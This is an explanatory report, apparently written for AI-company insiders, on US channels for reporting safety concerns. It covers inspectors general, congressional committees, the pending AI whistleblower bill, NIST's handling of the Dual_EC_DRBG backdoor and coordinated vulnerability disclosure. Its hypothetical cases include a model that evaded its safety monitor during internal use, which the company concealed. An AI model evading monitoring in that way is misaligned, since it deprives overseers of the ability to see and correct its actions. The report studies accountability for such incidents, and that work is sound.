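Staff of the intelligence agencies and of their contractors can use a special procedure to get a complaint about an "urgent concern" to Congress. Urgent concerns include serious or flagrant problems in an intelligence activity that bear on national security, false statements to Congress, and reprisals. Differences of opinion about public policy do not qualify. The intelligence community's inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, then sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can go to the committees, but must follow the director's instructions on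 how to do so securely. No court can review these decisions.

The procedure is the fastest in the federal system, but it depends on the director's cooperation. In August 2019 the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director, Joseph Maguire, consulted the Justice Department, which concluded that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity, and Maguire missed the seven-day deadline. Congress received the complaint in late September, after Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

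The current director, Jay Clayton, may have a conflict of interest in handling AI complaints because he also deals with the largest developers as head of the Super Intelligence Force. A complaint that one of them had concealed a failure on a classified system would reach Clayton before it reached Congress.

### Keeping the source's name secret

How well an inspector general must protect a source's identity depends on how the source gets in touch. The Inspector General Act forbids the office to reveal the identity of an employee who complains, unless the employee consents or the inspector general decides that disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. But "employee" means someone who works for the agency, so an engineer at a private company might not qualify. A different section of the Act requires each office to keep a reporting link on its website. That section gives the same protection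 to any individual who uses the link, and lets people report anonymously. An engineer who reports another way, such as by talking to an investigator at a conference, might not have that protection.

For intelligence staff, a further exception lets the inspector general identify the source to the Justice Department officials who decide whether to prosecute. The inspector general decides whether identifying a source is "unavoidable".

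An insider who later complains of retaliation gives up most of this secrecy. The contractor statutes forbid the office to release information from or about that person unless the person consents, another federal law requires it, or it is necessary for the investigation. The company has to know who is complaining to answer the accusation, and it receives a copy of the final report. This is hard to avoid, but an engineer who has so far stayed anonymous should expect the company to learn who they are.

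### Independence since January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Defense Department's. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate them, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again. In February 2025, Trump also dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, a day after that office published a report criticizing the government's cuts to foreign aid.

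The vacancies have taken a long time to fill. According to Bureaucracy Times, a Senate committee was due to consider nominees for inspector general at the Interior and Education departments, NASA and the General Services Administration on 1 December 2026. Interior and Education both lost their inspectors general in the January 2025 dismissals. Career staff keep working under an acting head, who may, however, be more cautious about a case involving a company close to the White House.

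Inspectors general have also come under pressure through their funding. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports them, and several offices' websites went offline, along with the reporting forms that give outside sources their clearest protection. The budget office later released some of the money. In June 2026 the House passed an anti-fraud bill that many Democrats opposed, partly because they feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general (Newhouse (2026), in *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*).

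In September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes to the department's inspector general system and promised an end to anonymous complaints. The department-wide office was then investigating him for sending details of planned air strikes over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Its December report found that he had broken department policy and could have put American forces at risk. The report is the best recent evidence that career investigators will still report against a powerful official, but it does not show that they would do so when the complaint came from a confidential source whose name the official wanted.

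### Two technical complaints

Two earlier cases show how the Defense Department's inspector general has handled disputes that only specialists could judge. Nira Schwartz was an engineer at TRW, a contractor developing software to help missile interceptors tell warheads from decoys. TRW dismissed her in 1996 after she said the software did not work as the company claimed. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The inspector general's criminal investigators investigated her allegations.

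Investigators relied on a panel of scientists from laboratories that advised the missile-defence programme. The panel concluded that the software was well designed and worked properly, though with some limits. The Justice Department declined to join the lawsuit in 1999. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office pointed out that the panel had not itself processed the raw data from the test flight, so it had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim. The government later invoked the state secrets privilege, and the court dismissed the suit.

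An AI case could easily go the same way. The people best able to assess a model's transcripts often work with the company that made it, and they might rely on a summary because the full logs are too large or secret to share. Schwartz's experience suggests an insider should ask whether the office's experts will examine the original logs.

In the other case, the complaint was more successful, but the people who made it fared much worse. In September 2002, three former employees of the National Security Agency (NSA) and a congressional staff member complained about Trailblazer, an expensive system for analysing digital communications. They argued that ThinThread, a cheaper system the agency had built itself, worked better. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the investigators much of their evidence. The office's audit, finished in December 2004, found that the NSA was spending inefficiently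 on a system that could not fully exploit the available data. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than a billion dollars on it.

In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of all five complainants during an investigation into leaks to the *New York Times* about warrantless surveillance. Prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies in 2010 but dropped those charges the following year, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that his colleagues had given the Justice Department information about the complainants. Whether or not he was right, the office took more than two years to reach a sound technical judgement and then could not protect the people who had helped it.

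### The two test disclosures

If the company in the concealed incident has no federal contract or grant, an inspector general would have little reason to take the case. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and the trade-secret immunity would protect the engineer in reporting to an inspector general, but the office would probably refer the evidence elsewhere. The main exception is the Commerce Department's inspector general, who could investigate whether someone had deceived a federal agency if the company had repeated its false statement to the testing centre.

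This changes considerably if the company has a government contract. Suppose it supplies the Defense Department with coding agents that run under the same monitor, and has told officials that the monitor has never missed a case of evasion. The engineer would then have evidence of a possible contract-related violation and could submit the transcripts anonymously through the inspector general's website. The office could subpoena the missing logs. It could also audit how all of the department's AI suppliers monitor their agents, which would help protect the engineer, because asking one company about nine particular days could reveal the source.

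The inspector general would probably need help to interpret the transcripts. The department has AI specialists, but some of them may have chosen the product or depend on it. If the office established that the company had lied to win or keep the contract, the Justice Department could seek three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The contract would also give the whistleblower federal protection against retaliation in addition to California's, and the company could not use a nondisclosure agreement to waive the federal protection.

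For the lawful danger, an inspector general at least counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53, whether or not the company has a contract. The four people who wrote the memo could therefore report to one with the same protection they would have if they reported to California's attorney general, but the research engineer may again not be covered.

If the company has a federal contract, neither the engineer's job duties nor the absence of a broken rule matters. The engineer would still have to show a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific. The memo would help, and disagreement among competent researchers would not by itself make the belief unreasonable. But the company would argue that the harm was speculative and years away, and that a privately funded training run was unrelated to its government work. The engineer would have a better answer to that last point under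 the defence statute, because its wording does not tie the danger to a contract.

The engineer should leave the training plan out of the disclosure, because the trade-secret immunity still requires a suspected violation of law. The contractor statutes forbid an employer to punish the engineer for the disclosure, and a lawsuit over the plan might count as punishment, but relying on that would be unwise.

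The inspector general could do little about the training run itself, because the office reviews government programmes and no federal programme is paying for the run. It could warn the officials who would decide whether to buy the finished model, and they could insist on evidence that the company's monitoring works before signing. The statutes also let the engineer go straight to the official who manages the existing contract. That might be quicker, but that official probably speaks to the company every week and has no comparable duty to keep the engineer's name secret.

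## Committees and members of the US Congress

Congress can question an AI company that has no federal contract and has broken no law, which an inspector general normally cannot do. Its committees can subpoena almost any document that would help them decide whether the country needs a new law. But Congress cannot fine a company or order it to stop a training run, and no general law requires its members to protect a source.

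### What Congress can do with a disclosure

Most disclosures start with an aide, who interviews the source in private, reads any documents and advises the member on what to do next. The member may then write to the company. Companies have no legal duty to answer such a letter, although large ones usually do.

Accepting an invitation to testify at a hearing is also voluntary. On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley heard from researchers and legal scholars instead, and used the session to promote a planned bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

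A committee needs a subpoena to compel an answer. The courts require its inquiry to concern something Congress could legislate on, and AI safety clearly qualifies. The committee does not need to suspect an offence, and it can reject trade secrecy as a reason for withholding a document.

Enforcing a subpoena can take months or years. Defying one is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Under a 1978 statute that does not cover the House, the Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply. From January 2027, Democrats investigating a company on good terms with the White House could not count on President Trump's Justice Department to prosecute, so the Senate's power to go to court may matter more.

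Congress acts fastest on issues that anger both parties. During an inquiry into whether Nvidia's chips reached China illegally, House members questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors for 12 hours on 1 December (Viviani, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s marathon House interview leaves lawmakers unconvinced*). Huang testified in the Senate two days later, and senators wanted to hear from Cabinet officials and Nvidia's board next (Touchberry, 2026, *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony*). AI safety is less likely to unite the parties. Liu notes that senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

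A committee can also refer evidence to the Justice Department, the SEC or a state attorney general, none of which has to act on it. But members can keep asking an agency what it has done. Federal agencies depend on Congress for their budgets, so asking may be the most useful thing a member can do for someone whose tip has gone unanswered.

### Committee chairs and other members

How much of this is available to a source depends on whom they tell, because the majority party chooses every committee chair, and the chair controls the agenda and most of the staff.

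| Action | Committee chair | Minority or individual member |
|---|---|---|
| Interview a source in private | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the company | Yes, with a subpoena as a credible threat | Yes, but with no threat behind it |
| Hold a hearing | Decides the subject and most of the witnesses | Can question witnesses, and the committee's minority can ask for a day with its own |
| Issue a subpoena | Often alone in the House, but usually with a committee vote or the senior minority member's consent in the Senate | No |
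| Refer evidence to an agency | Yes | Yes |

The federal law on false statements also gives a committee chair an advantage over individual members. For Congress, it covers investigations and reviews conducted under the authority of a committee or other congressional office. A company that lied in response to a committee's formal inquiry would risk prosecution, but lying in reply to one member's letter might not break this law.

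A minority member can still be a good person to approach. Chairs sometimes have reasons to protect a company, such as loyalty to a president who supports it, and members of the other party don't share those reasons. In the Senate, a source who persuades both the chair and the senior minority member has usually removed the main procedural obstacle to a subpoena.

### Which committees have a claim on AI

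No congressional committee has sole jurisdiction over AI. For example, Hawley's hearing on rogue AI risks took place in the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, as LaCasse notes in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The committees below have the strongest claims to jurisdiction.

| Committee | Relevant responsibility |
|---|---|
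| Senate Commerce, House Science | The federal testing centre and its parent agency, NIST |
| Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce | Consumer protection and the technology industry |
| Senate and House Judiciary | Criminal law and companies' liability for harm |
| Senate Homeland Security, House Oversight | Federal agencies and contractors, and in the Senate also cybersecurity |
| Senate Banking, House Financial Services | The SEC |
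| Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs | Export controls on chips and models |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) | Employment law, including the pending bill on AI whistleblowers |
| Intelligence and Armed Services committees in both chambers | Classified and military uses |

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicts many more hearings and subpoenas in the Nvidia inquiry after that. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

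The change of control also makes December an awkward time to approach a committee. Republican chairs have a few weeks left, and many of their aides will lose their jobs. Subpoenas from House committees expire with the old House, and new committees often take weeks to adopt rules and hire staff. Some Democrats with experience of whistleblowers are also leaving. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, and Gary Peters, who holds the same position on Homeland Security, both chose not to run again. A source who has confided in a departing member or aide should ask who will take over the file.

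### How well Congress keeps a secret

The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so neither the company nor a journalist can use it to request a source's documents from Congress. House and Senate rules generally keep investigative records closed for 50 years.

Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody can sue or prosecute members of Congress for what they do as legislators. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected both the senator and an aide who had helped him, but not their arrangement with a private publisher. A member who revealed a source's name or a company's training method at a hearing would have the same protection, so neither the source nor the company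 could recover damages from the member.

But the clause can also keep a company from learning what a source gave Congress. In the early 1990s a paralegal copied thousands of internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and some reached Congress. The company subpoenaed two members of the House to get the documents back. In 1995 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce the subpoenas, because the company had no right to inspect material that members were using in their legislative work.

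Secrecy within Congress depends on committee rules and each office's practices. Under House rules, evidence taken in closed session can't be released unless the committee consents, and the Senate can expel a senator who reveals its confidential business. These rules cover formal proceedings but don't clearly cover an email to an aide, and they leave members free to give their impressions. For example, on the evening of Huang's closed interview, Viviani reported that House members were unconvinced.

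House rules also give every House member access to a committee's records, while the papers in a member's personal office belong to that member. An insider might therefore keep a document in fewer hands by giving it to a personal office, but that office lacks the committee's powers. The two parties' committee staff usually keep separate files, but a committee file may not stay with the aide who opened it.

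Leaks often come from staff who want attention for a story. In August 2022, the *Washington Post* published the disclosure by Peiter Zatko, a former head of security at Twitter, and said it had obtained a copy from a senior Democratic aide. The leak did not expose Zatko because he had already agreed to be identified, but an engineer who wanted to remain anonymous would have had no remedy.

In 2019 the House created what is now the nonpartisan Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which trains and advises members' staff on how to receive disclosures, protect sources and avoid mistakes such as contacting an agency without the source's consent. The office does not take disclosures, investigate them or represent whistleblowers. An insider could reasonably ask whether an aide has had the training. The Senate has no equivalent office.

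Before sending anything, an insider can ask the office to say in writing who will see the material, whether it will get the insider's consent before contacting the company or an agency, and what will happen to the file in January. A written promise would be hard to enforce, but an aide's refusal to give one would be useful information for the insider.

Personal phones are a further risk. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their Signal chats with an outside researcher (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). An engineer who messages a congressional aide from a phone that also has work accounts could be found out the same way, however careful the aide is.

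### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Federal law protects some people who write to Congress, including staff of listed companies who report shareholder fraud and employees of federal contractors. Most AI insiders have no such protection. On 15 May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to protect them, with three Democratic and two other Republican senators. His office quotes him as saying that AI whistleblowers had come to him and that nondisclosure agreements discourage people from talking to Congress.

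Under U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), also known as S. 1792, an employer could not punish someone for disclosing, or reasonably believing that they were disclosing, any of these:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
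- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

The second item would matter most, because it would apply even if no rule had been broken. Unlike California's SB 53, it also sets no minimum number of deaths. Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in any job if the company had paid them, but not unpaid testers. Permitted recipients would include the Attorney General, regulatory and law-enforcement agencies, any member or committee of Congress, and managers in the company. The bill would not protect someone who went to METR or a newspaper.

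Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The bill borrows the Labor Department procedure from an aviation law that allows only 90 days to file a complaint, so the same deadline would probably apply.

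The bill's first item covers only federal law, so a company's failure to file an incident report in California would not count unless it also fell under one of the other two items. The bill protects a "lawful act" of disclosure but creates no new immunity for handing over trade secrets. It also does not require the recipient to keep the source's name secret. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, think it would probably not protect people who report highly speculative future harms.

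AI whistleblower advocates want more protections than Grassley's bill offers. AIWI suggests prohibiting employers from impeding disclosures, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does, so that officials could punish employers for restrictive contracts before anyone lost a job over one. It also wants courts to be able to intervene early in retaliation cases, and some protection for people who go public when official channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch nonetheless call the bill the strongest federal proposal so far.

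The bill has stalled despite little open opposition. The Senate referred it to the HELP Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House. Twenty-two groups then urged the HELP chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In July 2026 PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it as in committee and showed no hearings or other activity. There is no sign of a committee vote since then.

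In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate does not appear to have adopted the amendment. Negotiators often settle the final text in December, so they could still include it. Otherwise both the amendment and S. 1792 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and supporters will have to start again with a new bill. Grassley would no longer be a committee chair, but they would still have sponsors in both parties.

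### Who could interpret the evidence

Congress once had its own technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s and wrote about 750 reports on subjects ranging from missile defence to genetic testing. The office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of some $22 million a year when the new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

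The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of the work. Its science and technology team dates from 2019, has more than 100 staff, and has published technology assessments on AI and a framework for auditing AI systems. The GAO has long experience of keeping sources confidential, and both parties take its reports seriously. But its studies often take a year or more. It also has a strong legal right to see federal agencies' records, but usually not those of private companies. It would therefore be better at checking whether the testing centre had ignored a warning than at establishing whether a model had deceived its monitor.

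Individual offices rely on a few scientists and engineers, many of them on fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship place people with technology backgrounds. A fellow who has trained models could interpret a transcript better than almost any career aide. But most fellows stay only a year or two, and an outside organisation often pays them. An insider should ask who pays the fellow and where they plan to work next, because either answer might be another AI company.

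Committees can also consult outside experts or borrow staff from federal agencies, including the testing centre. This gives them access to very good advice, but each adviser is one more person who could identify the source. Unlike the EU's AI Office, a committee cannot itself inspect a model, so it would have to judge from documents and testimony.

### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and messages before leaving the company in 2021. Her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC and gave redacted documents to Congress, and she gave material to the *Wall Street Journal*. On 5 October 2021 she told a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee that Facebook knew its products harmed some teenagers and had hidden this from the public.

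Senators of both parties praised her, and two of them, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced a children's online safety bill the following February. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The SEC has not announced a case based on her complaints. Facebook's most immediate concession was to pause its plans for a children's version of Instagram, which it did after the newspaper's articles and a week before she testified.

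Zatko's disclosure was closer to a dispute about AI safeguards, because it concerned technical controls inside the company. Twitter dismissed him in January 2022, saying he had performed poorly. That July he sent disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law. He alleged that thousands of employees had excessive access to sensitive systems and that the company had misled regulators about its security. He repeated these allegations to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 September 2022. Twitter said his account was full of inaccuracies.

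The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zatko had already signed a settlement worth about $7 million, with a nondisclosure agreement that allowed him to speak to Congress and file government complaints. His testimony made headlines, but Congress passed no law in response and no agency announced a penalty based on his claims. In both cases, Congress was much better at drawing attention to a problem than at resolving it. Both whistleblowers also used regulators and the press, so neither case shows what Congress can do on its own.

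On 17 September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Grassley's bill, which he introduced eight months later, would cover this kind of security lapse.

The best-known AI testimony of 2026 was scheduled for the New York City Council, not Congress. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, cited unsafe development as the reason for leaving Anthropic in a post on X on 8 September, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon was due to testify on 5 October before the council, which was considering a package of AI bills, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*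 (2026) reported. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

Coxon's public warning still had a quick effect in Washington. Within three days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill, and people familiar with the talks said the resignation was a large part of the reason. Coxon spoke under a real name. A confidential source gives up most of that influence, and has to persuade a member to use evidence that the source can't publicly vouch for.

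### The letter from 20 House Democrats

On 29 October 2026, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissal of the three OpenAI researchers. They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The questions included what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

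OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to this letter. On 31 August it had answered an earlier one from Casar, but according to the October letter, that reply left out the warnings that two employees had given executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The members learned about those warnings from the *New York Times*.

That omission shows the limits of a letter. Casar's questions may not have covered the warnings, and OpenAI had no obligation to volunteer them. If an insider had told Casar's staff about the warnings in August, they could have asked a precise question, which is much harder to answer incompletely. All 20 signatories were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena. Their party will choose the committee chairs from January, so a company that ignored the letter in November might then face the same questions under subpoena.

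### The two test disclosures

The engineer with evidence of the concealed incident would have reasonable but incomplete legal protection if they went to Congress. The federal trade-secret immunity should apply, since members of Congress probably count as federal officials. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects people who give information to a "public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". That clearly covers disclosures to a committee already investigating AI companies, but it is less certain to cover disclosures to a member's office that has not opened an inquiry. The engineer would be safer going to a committee, or reporting to California's attorney general before briefing Congress.

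Staff would find the case easier to understand than most technical disclosures, because the company's reviewers have already interpreted the transcripts. The committee could ask every frontier developer whether any model had evaded monitoring during internal use, and subpoena all their internal reviews. Sending the request to every developer would protect the engineer, as long as no member quoted the review or mentioned the nine days at a hearing. If the company repeated its denial to the committee, its executives could be prosecuted for making a false statement.

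The committee could not punish the company for the missing report, but it could make the incident public, and the company's customers, investors and regulators would then have to respond. This might be enough for an engineer who mainly wants the facts to come out. But publicity is the main danger for an engineer who mainly wants to stay anonymous, because the company would then search harder for the source.

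Congress is better equipped to deal with a danger that breaks no law than any agency that can only enforce existing rules. A committee may investigate a planned training run to decide whether the law should regulate it. It could therefore subpoena the memo and the training plan from the company, so the engineer would not have to hand over the plan without trade-secret immunity. The engineer would only have to describe the danger in general terms and tell staff which documents to request. A committee can also subpoena a willing witness, who is then answering a legal order instead of volunteering. This would make an engineer with a nondisclosure agreement much easier to defend, though a lawyer should check the details first.

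The engineer has weaker protection for the initial conversation, because Section 1102.5 would not apply and Congress may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. The contractor statutes would help if the company has a federal contract.

Grassley's bill would improve the engineer's position but leave some doubt about whether the disclosure was protected. The engineer could go to any member of Congress, with no need to work in safety or suspect a crime. However, the bill protects reports of a company's failure to respond *appropriately* to a danger, and the company would say it responded appropriately because the executives read the memo and discussed it before deciding to go ahead. The engineer would need a reasonable belief that the response was not appropriate, and the best evidence would be that staff would review only a sample of the agents' code changes.

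Timing is the greater obstacle. If the engineer made contact in early December, the training run would begin in mid-January, while the new committees were still organising. A House subpoena issued before Christmas would expire on 3 January. A Senate committee could act across the change of control, but only if both the outgoing and incoming chairs wanted to pursue the matter. A few members could still call the chief executive, and a company that expects to face their committee for the next two years might agree to have people review more of the code.

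New legislation would arrive too late for this run. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, the strongest of three recent proposals. It would let the federal testing centre limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Almost as soon as the bill became law, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous work, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. A memo like this one could still help members write those rules, especially on how much human oversight is enough, even if the run that prompted it had finished by then.

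## Standards bodies and programmes that take reports of software flaws

Laws on technology usually leave the detail to standards, which are published documents that set out an agreed way to build, test or manage something. The people who write standards can understand a technical warning better than most congressional aides, but they cannot investigate a company, and they work largely in public. Separate programmes take confidential reports of software flaws from strangers every day. They have far more practice with technical tips than any AI regulator, but they deal only with flaws that a software maker can fix.

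### Who writes standards

NIST, which houses the federal AI testing centre, is a public body. Federal agencies must follow its main security standards on systems outside national security, and companies around the world adopt many of them voluntarily. The other large standards organisations are private or belong to their members:

- ISO and IEC, international organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. The American representative, ANSI, is a private non-profit.
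- IEEE, a professional association of engineers.
- CEN and CENELEC, European associations of national bodies, which are writing standards that companies can use to show they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act.

Committees write the standards, and most members are specialists whose employers pay for their time. A company that will have to follow a standard has good reason to send someone. NIST's staff also edit drafts and chair working groups alongside people from industry, according to its rules for cryptographic standards (NIST, 2016). Members comment on a draft, and the editors revise it until nobody maintains a serious objection.

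This procedure is poorly suited to a confidential tip. The committee may include employees of the accused company and its competitors. It cannot demand logs, and it can produce only general text that applies to everyone. Most members are not government officials, so the federal trade-secret immunity would not cover a disclosure to them.

NIST's staff are federal officials, but the 2016 rules commit them to posting and publicly answering every comment on a draft. If a comment contains legally protected information, NIST works out with the sender what it can release. If the protected information affects the standard, NIST tries to publish a meaningful summary.

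### The warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG

The best-documented case of a standards body responding to a technical warning concerns Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm for generating random numbers. Computers use such numbers to create secret encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, supplied the algorithm, and NIST included it in a guideline in 2006.

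The algorithm keeps a secret number, s, and uses two public values, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. To produce an output, it multiplies Q by s and discards a few digits of the result. It then multiplies P by s to get the next secret number. Someone who sees only the output can't feasibly work backwards to s. But whoever chose P and Q might know a number d for which P = d × Q. There are so few discarded digits that this person could use a computer to try every possibility, then multiply the full result by d. This gives d × (s × Q) = s × P, the next secret number, which determines every later output.

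Members of the committee drafting a parallel standard for the financial industry, including NIST, learned of the possible backdoor in 2005. In March 2006 the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing a separate fault, a slight bias in the generated numbers. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the possible backdoor at a major cryptography conference. According to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), the early papers on bias missed NIST's comment deadline but arrived before NIST had finished editing the standard.

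NIST thought a backdoor was unlikely and kept the algorithm, which the Defense Department was already using. It added an optional method for generating new values of P and Q, but products still had to include the original values to get NIST's certification. A NIST researcher who asked where P and Q came from was told that the NSA did not want the subject discussed. After the security writer Bruce Schneier raised the problem in *Wired* in 2007, NIST replied that it had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time".

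Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the algorithm the default in one of its products. According to Bloomberg, hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the values in Juniper Networks' equipment in 2012, which gave them a backdoor of their own.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicating that the agency had weakened an encryption standard. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST removed it from the draft guideline in April 2014 and from the final version the following year. The mathematics had not changed since 2007, but NIST now had evidence about the NSA's intentions, which it got through a leak to the press.

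### The 2014 review

NIST then asked its outside advisers to find out what had gone wrong. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the report of its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes individual assessments by several experts. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that either the bias or the possible backdoor should have been enough to remove the algorithm. NIST had no specialist in this branch of mathematics and deferred to the NSA, which had such specialists. Felten also observed that successful standards committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that looks harmless and has one determined backer.

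John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the guideline, was just as critical. In slides titled *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) said that the editors had "ignored or minimized" outside feedback. NIST also had no clear address for warnings that arrived when no draft was open for comment, though Kelsey said it planned to keep addresses open permanently.

NIST (2015) put an extra $6 million into this work and let people appeal if it failed to follow its own procedures. It also agreed to acknowledge the NSA's contributions openly. Kostyuk and Landau report that by 2019 NIST employed more than 12 cryptographers, up from four when it approved the algorithm.

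The reforms addressed NIST's lack of expertise and made it harder for a powerful agency to influence a standard in private. But they did so by making the process more public, which makes NIST a worse place to send a confidential disclosure. Kelsey said in 2015 that NIST was still deciding how to make private comments "more-or-less public". The cryptographers who warned about Dual_EC_DRBG could publish their arguments because they had worked from a public document. An engineer with an AI company's internal review cannot publish arguments based on it without revealing a likely source. NIST could also withdraw its own guideline in 2013, but it cannot withdraw a company's AI model.

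### How coordinated disclosure works

Someone who finds a security flaw in a product can tell its maker privately and publish the details once users can protect themselves. This is called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded team at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped to arrange it since 1988. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs a similar service. CISA also pays the non-profit MITRE to run the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a unique number.

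CERT/CC describes the process step by step:

1. The finder submits a report, and can expect a response within three days.
2. Analysts check the report and decide whether to take the case. They may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or because they lack time.
3. CERT/CC contacts the maker and sets a publication date, typically 45 days after its first attempt at contact.
4. The maker develops a patch, and CERT/CC may help to test it and warn other companies whose products contain the same code.
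5. The maker or CERT/CC assigns a CVE number. Both the maker and the finder usually see a draft of the public notice a week or two before it appears.
6. CERT/CC publishes the notice, in most cases even if the maker has not fixed the flaw or never replied.

*Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*, a CERT/CC notice of 16 November 2026, shows the kind of case where a coordinator helps. Several Mac programs treated file names spelled with "ß" and "ss" as different, while the Mac's file system treated them as the same, so an attacker could overwrite protected files. One finder would have struggled to coordinate all the companies involved.

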